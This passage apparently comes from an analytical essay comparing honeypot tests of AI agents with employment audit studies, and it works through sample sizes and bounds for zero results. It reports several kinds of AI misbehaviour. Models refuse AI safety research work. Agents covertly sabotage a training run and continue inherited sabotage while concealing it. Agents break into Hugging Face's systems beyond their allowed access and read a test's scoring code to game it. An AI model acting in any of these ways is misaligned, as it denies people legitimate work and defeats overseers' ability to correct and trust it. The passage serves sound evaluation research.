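The first two changes fit an agent that wants to survive and sabotages only when it would help. The results for the tools don't fit, because such an agent has no clear reason to give up when it loses one tool and resume when it loses the rest. In some versions, telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later also increased scheming, apparently because it drew the agent's attention to the chance to edit the file first. The researchers concluded that associations prompted by the text drove the behaviour more than strategy did.

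The Comet result also limits what we can conclude from DeepMind's result of zero. That result covers only one configuration, a model "without added prompts", but companies that build products on a model write their own long instructions, some of which encourage the same persistence that raised these rates. A developer should therefore run its honeypots with the instructions its agents receive in use. Because of these instructions, two harmful agency prompts out of ten is a more worrying result than it first appears.

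### Realism against breadth

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse in another simulated test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed it in a fictional AI laboratory, where it secretly sabotaged a training run in 11 of 20 trials. In another 8, it interfered without permission but told the team.

 The researchers had looked for scenarios that would make models fail, and they had refined this one against Gemini 3.1 Pro among others.

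The scenario gave the agent a strong reason to object. According to the project's records, the agent had worked with the team for two months and had opposed the experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead had then overruled it and restricted its posting rights. None of the DeepMind honeypots gave an unprompted model a grievance like this.

With only 20 runs, the rate of secret sabotage in this scenario could be from about a third to three quarters. More runs would narrow that range but would not show how often a working agent ends up in such a dispute. An audit researcher who tried hundreds of résumés and reported only the one with the largest gap would have the same problem. This parallel is an inference, and it does not hold when a developer wants to fix the model, because a single reproducible failure is useful for that even if the situation is rare.

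The role of suspicion is unclear here as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of the 20 runs, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to support any conclusion. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 acted secretly, and only once, but several interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 would get a perfect score on a test that counts only covert acts, yet it blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, telling the team each time.

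These results illustrate a trade-off between realism and breadth. A honeypot in real code can cover only situations for which the company has suitable code, and people have to find and prepare each one. If an unprompted model misbehaves there, the behavior is hard to dismiss as role-play. A simulation can stage a budget dispute or an ethical quarrel within minutes, but the tester then has to work out whether the model treated it as real. *AutoHoney*'s software makes real-code honeypots easier to produce, though it still needs a codebase that contains something worth sabotaging.

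A tester could use the two methods in sequence. If a simulation suggests that agents turn to sabotage after someone overrules them, the tester could look for a real project whose records show that an agent was overruled, and build the honeypot there. A failure in both settings would be much stronger evidence than a failure in the simulation alone.

### Refusal instead of sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute's case study also found no confirmed sabotage in four models, even though the auditor's usual instructions were to get the model to sabotage the task unnoticed. Souly and colleagues built each scenario from four elements: the aim of the research, the kind of work, whether the research would change the tested model, and whether the agent worked alone.

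A judge model flagged a few runs as sabotage. Human reviewers read a sample of these and found that the agent had usually given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The researchers also note that a judge is hard to tune without confirmed examples of sabotage. Prompted model organisms, like those DeepMind used, would have supplied some. Without them, the review is good evidence that the flags were false alarms but weaker evidence that the judge missed nothing.

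Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work at all. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The aim of the research affected refusals most. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 objected, for example, to reducing another model's self-preservation or its readiness to report wrongdoing. They sometimes wrote that an AI system should not take part in its own training without human approval. Removing the threat of replacement did not change the overall refusal rate, although it had a large effect on Gemini's sabotage in the budget scenarios.

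Refusals complicate the finding of no sabotage. An agent that refuses a task has no chance to do it badly on purpose, and it is most likely to refuse the tasks it most objects to, which are also the ones it has a motive to sabotage. The finding therefore comes mainly from tasks the models were willing to do. Open refusal is still much safer than secret sabotage, because the people in charge know about it.

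The refusals also occurred outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 twice declined to help the Institute's staff with their own research. One request was to format some text that contained descriptions of the test scenarios. The other was to edit transcripts so that models would say they were in real use when they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 agreed to the second request after the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, but the early Opus 4.5 still refused. Two cases are too few to confirm how often the models refuse, but few honeypot results have even that much support from real use.

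UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later round of tests, covering four newer Claude models and 297 scenarios. None of the models sabotaged research unprompted. The two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused, so there are now few cases in which a refusal could have hidden sabotage.

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026), a research digest, reports that Mythos Preview completed only part of the task in 33.3% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 13.7%. The models openly left steps that would be hard to reverse, such as launching a training run, to a human. A developer would probably want this, but it also means that some runs ended before the most consequential step.

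The Institute added a test in which the agent receives a work history, written by another model, that already contains sabotage. The agent can correct the sabotage, ignore it or continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it concealed from the user what it had revealed in its reasoning in 65% of cases. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5–8%.

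Such a test can distinguish models that all score zero when they have to start the sabotage themselves. However, UK AISI says it is unclear how continuing sabotage relates to starting it. A model might also notice that it did not write the earlier steps and not continue them for that reason. According to the digest, every model called all of these transcripts tests when asked. Opus 4.7, which had the cleanest record, also brought up testing in 21.7% of the runs where it wasn't asked, the highest rate the Institute had recorded.

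### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, the same month as the Institute's incident with Mythos 5, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) asked in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* whether existing alignment tests could have predicted the break-in. In September they published a reproduction that used publicly available models in a simplified copy of the original setting.

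The incident began with tasks that the agents could not complete with the access they had. Slocum and colleagues follow OpenAI's own account in dividing what happened next into four kinds of misbehaviour. They built an environment for each kind and ran each model 64 times in each environment.

| What the agents did | How readily models did it in the reproduction |
|---|---|
| Wrote files to a shared system in ways its owners did not intend | GLM 5.2 did so in 7 of 64 runs |
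| Asked other agents for help | Rare across the models tested |
| Shared solutions and security flaws with other agents | Varied greatly between models |
| Used those flaws to reach outside systems | Very common |

The models asked for help much more often when the researchers added one sentence to the instructions saying that the model had been trained to collaborate with other agents. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's internal model, which had received that kind of training, may have asked for help more readily than the public models. Closely related models also differed in how often they reasoned about other agents. GLM 5.2 did so in 2% of runs of the third environment, while its successor, GLM 5.3, did so in 92% and often shared what it had found.

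The rates are not estimates of what happened at OpenAI. The simplified setting gave agents fewer things to try, which may have concentrated their attention on the misbehaviour. Scripted messages stood in for the other agents, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what messages the original agents saw. The reproduction does show that the ingredients were present in several public models, not just in one internal system.

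Slocum and colleagues conclude that standard alignment tests do not measure most of these behaviours, and that safety researchers had not singled them out as especially worrying. Some looked minor in isolation. The damage came from their combination over many thousands of runs, whereas most tests look for one kind of misbehaviour in one run. Something an agent does once in a thousand runs will happen repeatedly over many thousands, but a tester who runs the test 64 times will probably never see it.

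GLM 5.2's reasoning in the first environment shows how a test can measure the wrong behavior. In 47 of 64 runs, the reasoning included concerns that making up the missing data would be deceptive. It included doubts about hacking in only 2 runs, and the model hacked anyway in both. An honesty test built on the same task would probably have given it a good score.

The original agents had also recognised that they were in ExploitGym, a well-known public benchmark, but they still broke into a real company's systems. In the reproduction, GLM 5.2 sometimes decided that the task was measuring its capabilities, and this encouraged it to try more inventive ways round the restrictions. Slocum and colleagues doubt that such beliefs were the main cause of the cheating, because agents tried to cheat in nearly all the runs, but only some agents thought the task was a test of capability.

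### Opportunities nobody thought to offer

DeepMind's honeypots probably would not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, though this is an inference. Those honeypots test whether an agent undermines its own oversight, while the agents in the incident seem at first to have been trying only to finish impossible tasks. *Gram*, a broad simulation, came closer to the incident than these realistic tests did, because it includes scenarios in which sabotage helps with a legitimate task. The DeepMind team had also noticed that Gemini's excessive pursuit of goals seemed to grow with capability.

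Impossible tasks may not fully explain the agents' behaviour. Slocum and colleagues cite a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents kept probing Hugging Face after obtaining the answers. METR suggests that they may have wanted to learn how the scoring worked, or that they had a general drive to explore or to serve the group. A honeypot that stopped when the agent finished its task would have missed this later probing.

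Running each copy of an agent in isolation prevents spillover, but it also means the test cannot detect agents that help each other misbehave. In the incident, the agents' influence on one another was part of the failure. This is less of a problem for audit researchers, who usually want to know how each employer treats applicants, not whether employers conspire.

Correspondence studies also miss some forms of discrimination, such as discrimination in pay or promotion. Audit researchers know about these because workers have complained and sued over them for decades. Testers of AI agents have a much shorter record of incidents to draw on, so each one is valuable. Lynch and colleagues, for instance, based one scenario on a real agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

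Tests built from past incidents mostly catch repeats of those incidents. Slocum and colleagues also had an auditing agent produce all four behaviours by itself. When it could learn from its earlier attempts, it needed 2.2 times less computing power to reach an 80% chance of producing the rarest one, the request for help. But it started from a description of each behaviour, which the researchers could write only because the incident had already happened. They leave open how to anticipate new kinds of misbehaviour.

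Testers can partly make up for this by reading runs for anything a user would object to, as well as for the misbehaviour they are testing for. While Slocum and colleagues were testing whether agents would ask for help, some agents broke into the test itself and read the code that scored them. They worked out that asking for help would raise their score, so they asked for it. An automatic count would have recorded those requests as the misbehaviour under study. The researchers excluded these runs from their rates, but the agents had done something more serious than the test was designed to measure.

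## How many tests are needed, and what a zero result shows

Slocum and colleagues ran each model 64 times in each environment, and researchers at LASR Labs ran most of their settings 100 times. Whether that many runs is enough depends on how rare the misbehaviour is and how much scenarios differ. Audit researchers face the same two problems, since callbacks can be rare and employers differ, and they have worked on the sample-size calculations for longer.

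### Planning a study of callbacks

Before an audit, researchers choose the smallest gap they want to be able to find. They usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the true gap is that large, the study has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With callback rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of applications for each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

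The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For Bertrand and Mullainathan's rates of 9.65% and 6.45%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.001024, or about 1,130 applications per group. They sent more than twice that many, so their sample was large enough for the overall comparison.

The subgroups were too small. Among women applying for sales jobs, the gap was 1.54 percentage points, about half the overall gap. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applications needed, to about 4,600 per group. The researchers sent only 1,029 of these applications across both groups.

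A study this small can mislead even when it finds a significant gap. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, warns that a significant estimate from an underpowered study probably overstates the effect. With 1,029 résumés, the gap has a standard error of about 1.65 points, so only a measured gap of 3.2 points or more would be significant. If the true gap were 1.54 points, every significant result in the expected direction would be at least double the true gap.

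Comparisons between honeypot scenarios need even more runs, because the rates are so low. In the earlier example, an agent misbehaves in 0.4% of runs after a harmless task and 0.1% after an earlier opportunity. Although the first rate is four times the second, detecting the difference would take about 4,300 runs of each version, by the same formula.

### Pairs that agree and pairs that differ

Pairing can reduce the number of tests needed. In the Swedish experiment with Erik Johansson and Mohammed Said, 1,269 of the 1,552 employers invited both men or neither, and so gave no sign of which man they preferred. The evidence of a preference comes from the other 283 cases, the discordant pairs, in which 217 employers invited only Johansson and 66 invited only Said.

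McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the discordant pairs, those whose two results differ. If employers had no preference on average, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and 283 tosses would give about 141 heads, with a standard deviation of 8.4. Johansson's 217 is nine standard deviations above that. If the researchers had sent each application to a different employer, they would have needed slightly more than twice as many applications and about four times as many employers for the same precision.

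Pairing helped because some employers were keen to fill the job and others were not, which affected both men in the same way and so cancelled out of the comparison. It would not help if employers' replies to the two applications were unrelated. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, advise researchers to estimate in advance how often an employer will treat both applicants alike, and to use pairs if the estimate is more than half.

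The one-half threshold is right only when callback rates are near 50%. Two unrelated decisions, each with a 10% chance of a callback, agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time, because most employers call nobody. At such rates agreement can't fall below 80%, so the rule would always favour pairing, even when pairing gained nothing. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson later added that unpaired designs can need fewer applications even when agreement is above one half. It is safer to compare the expected agreement with the agreement that chance would produce. In the Swedish data these were 82% and 63%, which clearly favours pairing on statistical grounds, although pairing also raises the risk of detection.

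In a study that measures a single rate, agreement among one employer's replies has the opposite effect and increases the sample needed. When a study sends several applications to each employer, Lahey and Beasley multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of applications per employer and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, a measure of how alike one employer's replies are. For researchers without a pilot study, they suggest a ρ between 0.10 and 0.30, so four applications per employer would require a sample 1.3 to 1.9 times as large.

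This correction is presented as general, but it is too pessimistic when each employer receives both versions, because the shared part of the replies cancels out. Most honeypot tests measure a rate instead of comparing two versions, so nothing cancels out and the full correction applies to runs that resemble one another.

### A gap that differs between companies

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, wanted to know which companies discriminate, as well as how much companies discriminate on average. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They planned to sample 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and to send each job four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They left a day or two between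 pairs to avoid detection.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was still 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other details of the applications. About 13,000 applications would have been enough to detect an average gap that size. The researchers needed many more because the gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

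Even a thousand applications to one company do not measure its gap precisely. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is larger than the average gap, though pairing reduces it somewhat. Kline and colleagues therefore used the results from all the companies to judge each one. If many companies discriminate, a large gap at any one company is more likely to be real. They classified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce at most about one false alarm among the 23. Being outside that group does not show that a company treats applicants equally. The data were compatible with all 108 companies favouring white names at least slightly.

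The results for gender show how an average of zero can hide discrimination by individual companies. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, which was larger than the racial gap's.

### From a market to a single employer

Kline and Walters's *Audits as Evidence* (2019), revised as *Reasonable Doubt* (2021), examines how much a researcher can conclude about one job from a handful of applications. It treats an audit as thousands of tiny experiments, one for each job. Suppose an employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two with white names. An employer who ignored race and called two of the four would choose that pair one time in six, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of discrimination.

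Results from the other jobs in the study strengthen the evidence that a job discriminates when both of its callbacks go to white names. Among the jobs with two callbacks in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% did not discriminate, and both callbacks went to white names in 34%. A job that does not discriminate would produce this pattern with probability 1/6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a job with this pattern does not discriminate is therefore at most (1/6 × 0.56)/0.34, or 27%. In a later experiment with jobs for recent graduates, the corresponding figure was 15%.

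Using that later experiment, they estimate that 17% of employers discriminate by race. An audit with ten applications per job could identify 7% to 10% of these employers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others. Out of 1,000 employers, it would catch at most 17 of the 170 that discriminate and wrongly flag one or two others. An employer that passed would still have about a 16% chance of being one that discriminates, hardly lower than the original 17%.

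This audit rarely flags jobs that don't discriminate, but it misses many that do, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a job doesn't discriminate. In the medical terms that *Adaptive Correspondence Experiments* (Avivi, Kline and colleagues, 2021) applies to audits, it has high specificity (the share of non-discriminating jobs that it leaves unflagged) and low sensitivity (the share of discriminating jobs that it flags).

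One reason for the low sensitivity is that many employers call back nobody. Avivi and colleagues fitted a model to the same experiment, which covered 2,305 jobs, and estimated that at 53% of them even a white applicant had less than a 1% chance of a callback. Employers filling these jobs treat everyone alike during the study, even if they would discriminate among applicants they wanted. Lahey and Beasley make a similar point about fictitious applicants who are too weak to get replies.

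Avivi and colleagues propose giving up on these jobs early. In their simulations, an auditor can send up to eight applications to each job and decides on the next one after seeing the replies so far. The auditor begins with strong white applicants and abandons the job if the first three get no callback, which happens at 72% of jobs. If the first application gets a callback, the auditor switches to strong Black applicants. This adaptive design found about 14% of the discriminating jobs with fewer than three applications per job, while a fixed design needed eight. Sending fewer applications also makes the employer less likely to notice the study. However, the auditor needs a pilot study to learn how employers differ, and no one in the simulations changed their behaviour because of the audit.

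A honeypot scenario can also be unresponsive, though this comparison is an inference. If the agent never opens the file that contains the opportunity, or if no goal would give an agent a reason to take it, a hundred clean runs are as uninformative as a hundred applications to an employer who isn't hiring. Researchers can see when an employer isn't responding because neither group gets a callback, but in a honeypot test an agent that had no real opportunity to misbehave looks the same as one that behaved well.

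### No misbehaviour in a thousand runs

The binomial arithmetic that gives the number of applications a job seeker needs to send also applies to a test with no events. In *The Unrealized Potential of Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Vuolo, Lindsay and colleagues point out that people with lower callback rates must send more applications to be confident of getting a callback. At Bertrand and Mullainathan's rates, an applicant with a white-sounding name would need 30 applications for a 95% chance of at least one callback, and one with a Black-sounding name would need 45.

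A honeypot tester can turn this calculation round. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no events in 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.3%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

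With an upper bound of 0.3% on its misbehavior rate, an agent that handles 100,000 comparable tasks could still misbehave in 300 of them. With 64 runs, the number Slocum and colleagues used, a zero result rules out only rates above about 4.6%.

### Ten scenarios are not a thousand

The rule of three assumes that every run is an independent draw from the situations the tester cares about. Honeypot testers more often write a few scenarios and run each many times. If one scenario offers no real temptation, all its runs will probably be clean for that reason.

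Lahey and Beasley's formula gives a rough estimate of how much correlation between runs weakens a zero result. Suppose a tester runs ten scenarios 100 times each and sees no misbehaviour. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, the formula divides the 1,000 runs by 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7. The runs then provide only as much information as about 33 independent runs, and the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate rises from 0.3% to about 9%.

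Repeating the ten scenarios more often would hardly help, because the effective number of runs cannot exceed 10/0.3, which is also about 33. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 50 scenarios would raise the effective number to about 149 and lower the bound to 2%.

When misbehaviour is rare, the correlation is roughly the rate of misbehaviour in the scenarios that provoke it. If 1% of scenarios provoke misbehaviour in 30% of their runs and the other 99% never do, the correlation is about 0.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misbehaviour was zero in Google DeepMind's honeypots without added prompts and 11 in 20 in Lynch and colleagues' fictional laboratory. The two tests differed in many ways, but the gap suggests that correlations this high are realistic.

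A tester who has seen no misbehaviour cannot use the results to estimate the correlation between runs of the same scenario. This correlation is the variation between scenarios divided by the total variation. If all 1,000 runs are clean, both are zero, and the estimate is zero divided by zero. That result is consistent with the runs being independent, but also with each scenario determining the outcome of all its runs.

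In the second case the tester has only ten independent observations. Solving (1 − *q*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.05 gives *q* = 26%, so up to 26% of scenarios like these could still trigger misbehaviour every time they are run. A tester who knows nothing about the correlation must also use 26% as the bound on the average rate, because the 9% figure depends entirely on the assumed correlation of 0.3.

Prompted model organisms could provide an estimate of the correlation between runs, because they misbehave at different rates in different scenarios. But an organism with a strong hidden goal may take almost every opportunity to misbehave, while an ordinary model might take only one kind. The ordinary model's runs could then be more closely correlated than the organism's.

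Both bounds also depend on how the tester chose the scenarios. Kline and colleagues started from a list of the 500 largest companies, applied stated criteria and went through the companies in random order, taking the newest posting. There is no comparable list of situations in which an agent might misbehave. The 26% therefore applies only to scenarios the same tester might have written in the same way, and the zero counts from real codebases have the same limit.

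### What the test could have caught

The calculations so far assume that the tester sees every act of misbehaviour. In practice, the agent has to encounter the opportunity, treat it as real and act on it, and the grader has to recognise what happened. If a test elicits a share *e* of the misbehaviour that would occur in the same situations in real use, and the grader catches a share *g* of that, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *e* × *g*).

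Suppose the agent suspects a test in half the runs and behaves perfectly in those, and the grader catches 80% of sabotage. The test has a sensitivity of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The bound rises from 0.3% to 0.75% for 1,000 independent runs, and from 9% to about 23% for the ten scenarios with a correlation of 0.3.

Testers can measure *g* by planting known sabotage in some records, but they need to plant enough of it. By the same reasoning as for the agent, a grader that catches all 20 planted cases could still miss up to 14% of such cases. Sabotage written by a tester may also be easier to spot than sabotage that a capable model tries to hide.

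The other factor, *e*, is much harder to measure. A prompted model organism's rate does not give *e* for an ordinary model, whose suspicion and motives may be different. No number of runs can make up for an *e* of zero. If a test never gives agents a way to communicate, ten million clean runs put no upper limit on how often they would help each other misbehave.

Low specificity creates the opposite problem, because false flags can outnumber true ones. If a model sabotages one run in 1,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, a thousand runs will produce about ten false flags and at most one true one. Similarly, when Kline and Walters simulated an auditor who accuses every employer whose results have a *p*-value below 0.01, most of the accusations were wrong. Human review of flagged runs, as in the UK AI Security Institute's case study, removes many false flags, but it cannot find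 sabotage that the grader didn't flag.

### Behaviour too rare to observe

A tester is unlikely to see a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs just by waiting, but can have another model search for situations that provoke it. When Slocum and colleagues did this for the four behaviours in the Hugging Face incident, the number of attempts varied greatly between behaviours, and the rarest accounted for most of the total cost.

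If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, an 80% chance of at least one success takes about 1.6/*p* attempts. That is 16 attempts if the auditing model succeeds one time in ten, and 1,600 if it succeeds one time in a thousand. The result measures how hard the behaviour is to provoke. To estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use, a tester would also have to know how often real work produces the situations that the auditing model invented.

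Researchers could also measure misbehaviour under strong temptation, where it is common, and extrapolate to weaker temptation. This approach is an inference from Heckman and Siegelman's threshold model, and its result depends on the assumed shape of a curve where there are no data. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 50% of runs when the temptation is exactly at the threshold and in 16% when it is one unit below. Three units below, the normal curve that Neumark used predicts a rate of 0.13%. The logistic curve that Avivi and colleagues used fits the two measured rates equally well but predicts 0.67%, five times as much. Audit researchers rarely have to extrapolate this far, because they can count callbacks directly.

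Extrapolation also assumes that the agent acts for the same reasons at every level of temptation. If a blatant temptation makes the agent suspect a test, the curve could bend at a point the tester has not measured.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between writing more scenarios and running the existing ones more often. If new scenarios cost nothing, the answer is to run each one once. Real ones take work, so let *b* be the cost of building a scenario, measured in runs. For a given correlation ρ, the bound after a zero result is lowest when the number of runs per scenario is about

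*m* = √(*b*(1 − ρ)/ρ)

Suppose a scenario in real code costs as much as 50 runs, the budget equals the cost of 2,000 runs, and the tester assumes a correlation of 0.3. The formula then gives about 11 runs per scenario.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Worth in independent runs | Bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 7.7% |
| 11 | 32 | 352 | 88 | 3.4% |
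| 100 | 13 | 1,300 | 42 | 7.1% |

The middle plan has about a quarter as many runs as the last one and a bound half as high. Its bound also stays fairly close to the best available if the guess about the correlation is wrong. If the true correlation were 0.1, the best choice would be 21 runs per scenario, which would give a bound of 1.5%, but 11 runs would still give 1.7%.

Software that generates honeypots, like *AutoHoney*'s, lowers the cost of each scenario. If creating a scenario cost as much as five runs, the tester could afford to create 250 scenarios, run each three times, and reach a bound of about 0.6%. This bound holds only if the scenarios differ substantially. Using 250 versions of one codebase with different company names may be little better than using one scenario, for the same reason that audit researchers worry about template bias.

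Audit researchers can vary several things at once without multiplying the sample. Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025), in *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response*, reanalyse an experiment in which supposed clients accused of drunk driving emailed 96 Californian lawyers. The emails signalled the client's race, gender and income, giving eight versions, and 12 lawyers received each one. Twelve lawyers reveal little about any one version, but all 96 contribute to the comparison by race. Nine of the 48 lawyers emailed under a Black-sounding name replied, compared with 18 of the 48 emailed under a white-sounding name.

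The 32 honeypot scenarios could follow the same pattern, with a threat to the agent in half of them, a human reviewer in half and a broad task in half, in every combination. Finding out whether one feature changes the effect of another takes more data than measuring one feature's overall effect. It means comparing the first feature's effect in scenarios with and without the second, and the difference between those two effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect.

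The budget is too small to make comparisons like these with an ordinary model that hardly ever misbehaves, since the 4,300 runs per version calculated earlier would exceed it several times over. If a prompted organism misbehaves in 20% of runs under one condition and 10% under another, about 200 independent runs per condition are enough. The tester can therefore use the organism to find which features matter and save most of the ordinary model's runs for the bound. Both conditions should use the same scenarios, because the similarity between runs then helps the comparison, as it does in a paired audit.

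A few organism runs can also serve as a pilot, in the spirit of Avivi and colleagues. If an organism with a suitable goal never takes the bait in a scenario, the tester can repair or drop the scenario before running the ordinary model on it. The bound will then cover only scenarios in which the organism acted, and the tester should report in how many it did not.

It makes sense to keep part of the budget in reserve. Setting aside 500 of the 2,000 leaves enough for 24 scenarios and raises the bound from 3.4% to 4.5%. If the agent commits sabotage in one of its 11 runs of a scenario, the tester can use the reserve to run that scenario several hundred more times. The tester should estimate the scenario's sabotage rate from the new runs alone, because the first result is the reason for picking that scenario. One sabotaged run in 11 would give an estimate of 9% even if the true rate were 1%.

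## Tests without deception, and what deception costs later tests

The budgets in the last section cover only computing time and scenario building. A covert test also deceives its subjects, and those who find out may be harder to deceive next time. Some audit researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure employers' preferences openly, while others have argued over when deception is acceptable.

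### Ratings that choose real candidates

Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, asked 72 employers to rate 40 résumés each and told them that all the résumés were hypothetical. The employers recruited graduating students from the University of Pennsylvania, an elite American university. In return for the ratings, each employer received the résumés of ten real students. An algorithm chose these to fit the preferences the employer's ratings revealed, so careless or insincere ratings would produce worse matches. This was the only reward, so employers who spent the half hour the task usually took presumably wanted good candidates.

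The researchers assembled the résumés from parts of real ones and varied grades, internships, skills and names at random. Employers used separate 1-to-10 scales to rate how interested they were in hiring each candidate, assuming the candidate would accept, and how likely the candidate was to accept. A callback mixes these two judgements, because an employer may not pursue a strong candidate who will probably go elsewhere.

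A grade average one point higher, such as 4.0 instead of 3.0, raised hiring interest by about 2.2 points. An internship at a prestigious firm added 0.9 points, and a second internship added almost 0.5. A summer job as a barista or cashier had no clear effect, which puts students who need summer wages at a disadvantage.

Race and gender made no clear difference overall. But the 21 employers looking for science and engineering students rated white women and non-white men about half a point below white men. After a correction for testing two groups of employers, the gap for white women is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02), while the gap for non-white men more plausibly could be (p ≈ 0.10). Employers in the whole sample also thought white women were less likely to accept an offer, so some callback gaps in ordinary audits may come from employers expecting a refusal.

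The ratings also help address Heckman's objection that an audit observes employers at only one level of applicant quality. Kessler and colleagues calculated the gap that an ordinary audit would have found if the cut-off for a callback were set at each point on the scale. A prestigious internship helped at every cut-off, while a degree from Wharton, Penn's business school, helped in the middle of the scale but not at the top. An audit of very selective employers would therefore probably have missed the preference for Wharton graduates.

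The method worked badly when the researchers repeated it at the University of Pittsburgh. An extra grade point raised interest by only 0.27 points, and employers gave a third of the résumés the lowest possible rating. Many of these employers needed a particular degree, which most of the hypothetical candidates lacked. A civil engineering firm complained that none of its ten real matches was studying civil engineering. In a second round, the researchers asked which degrees each employer would consider. Among candidates with those degrees, an extra grade point raised interest by 0.94 points.

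### Preferences that people would rather hide

This design gives employers little reason to reveal a racial preference they want to conceal. They knew that researchers would use their answers, and the algorithm ignored race and gender when it chose the ten students. A prejudiced employer could therefore rate Black and white names alike without getting worse matches. The researchers could have rewarded honesty about race by including race in the matching, but that would have helped employers discriminate.

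Kessler and colleagues accept that their method may be better at finding implicit bias, which people do not consciously act on, than explicit bias. The gap was larger in the second half of each block of ten résumés, when employers were spending less time on each one, which would fit a bias that emerges when people are tired. However, employers also sped up in the second half of the whole task, and the gap did not grow then. The study found no discrimination on average, which could mean that these employers treat candidates equally or that they hid their preferences. Over 90% of them said they considered diversity when hiring.

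Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian (2005) had better evidence of what employers conceal, because they could compare what the same employers said and did. They sent testers, some of whom presented a criminal record, to apply for entry-level jobs, and later surveyed the employers by telephone about how they would treat applicants with records. Employers who said they were likely to hire someone with a record were no more likely than the others to call one back. The survey answers also showed no difference in how employers would treat Black and white applicants with records, although employers had treated the Black and white testers with records very differently.

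Part of the mismatch may arise because answering a general question over the telephone differs from deciding about a particular applicant. Forster and Neugebauer reduced this problem in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* by sending 3,002 applications to German employers and, eight weeks later, showing the same employers almost identical profiles in a survey. They subtitled the paper "a cautionary tale". Neither this survey nor the telephone survey rewarded honest answers as incentivised rating does, so neither tests that method directly.

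Language models show a similar mismatch. When Slocum and colleagues reproduced the Hugging Face break-in, agents rarely expressed ethical reservations during the task. When prompted to reflect afterwards, they recognised that they had cheated and that this was wrong. One agent had written in its report that it took the answer from Hugging Face, but it called this cheating only when asked. In the replay of the AI Security Institute incident, most models went on to carry out an attack that they had condemned in separate sessions.

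Employers described their conduct as better than it was, while these agents criticised what they had just done. But asking an agent whether its action was right can suggest that it was wrong, and the agent may just agree. Testers could check for this by asking the same question after honest runs. If agents confess to cheating after those runs too, their confessions are weak evidence of what they recognised during the task.

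### What a model would have to gain

No source here reports using incentivised rating on an AI agent, so the following design is an inference. A tester could show a model 40 invented assignments, explain that they are invented, and ask how willing it would be to do each one. The tester would promise to use the ratings to choose ten real assignments for the model, and would then do so. This works only if the model cares which assignments it gets, believes the promise, and gets assignments it prefers by rating honestly.

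Employers gave up half an hour for the reward, which showed that they valued it. A model will usually complete the ratings whatever the tester offers, so its participation is not evidence that the reward matters to it. The tester would have to vary the reward, for example by telling half the copies that their ratings will be used to choose real assignments and telling the other half that they will not. Identical ratings from the two groups would be hard to interpret, because the model might be honest in both cases or indifferent in both.

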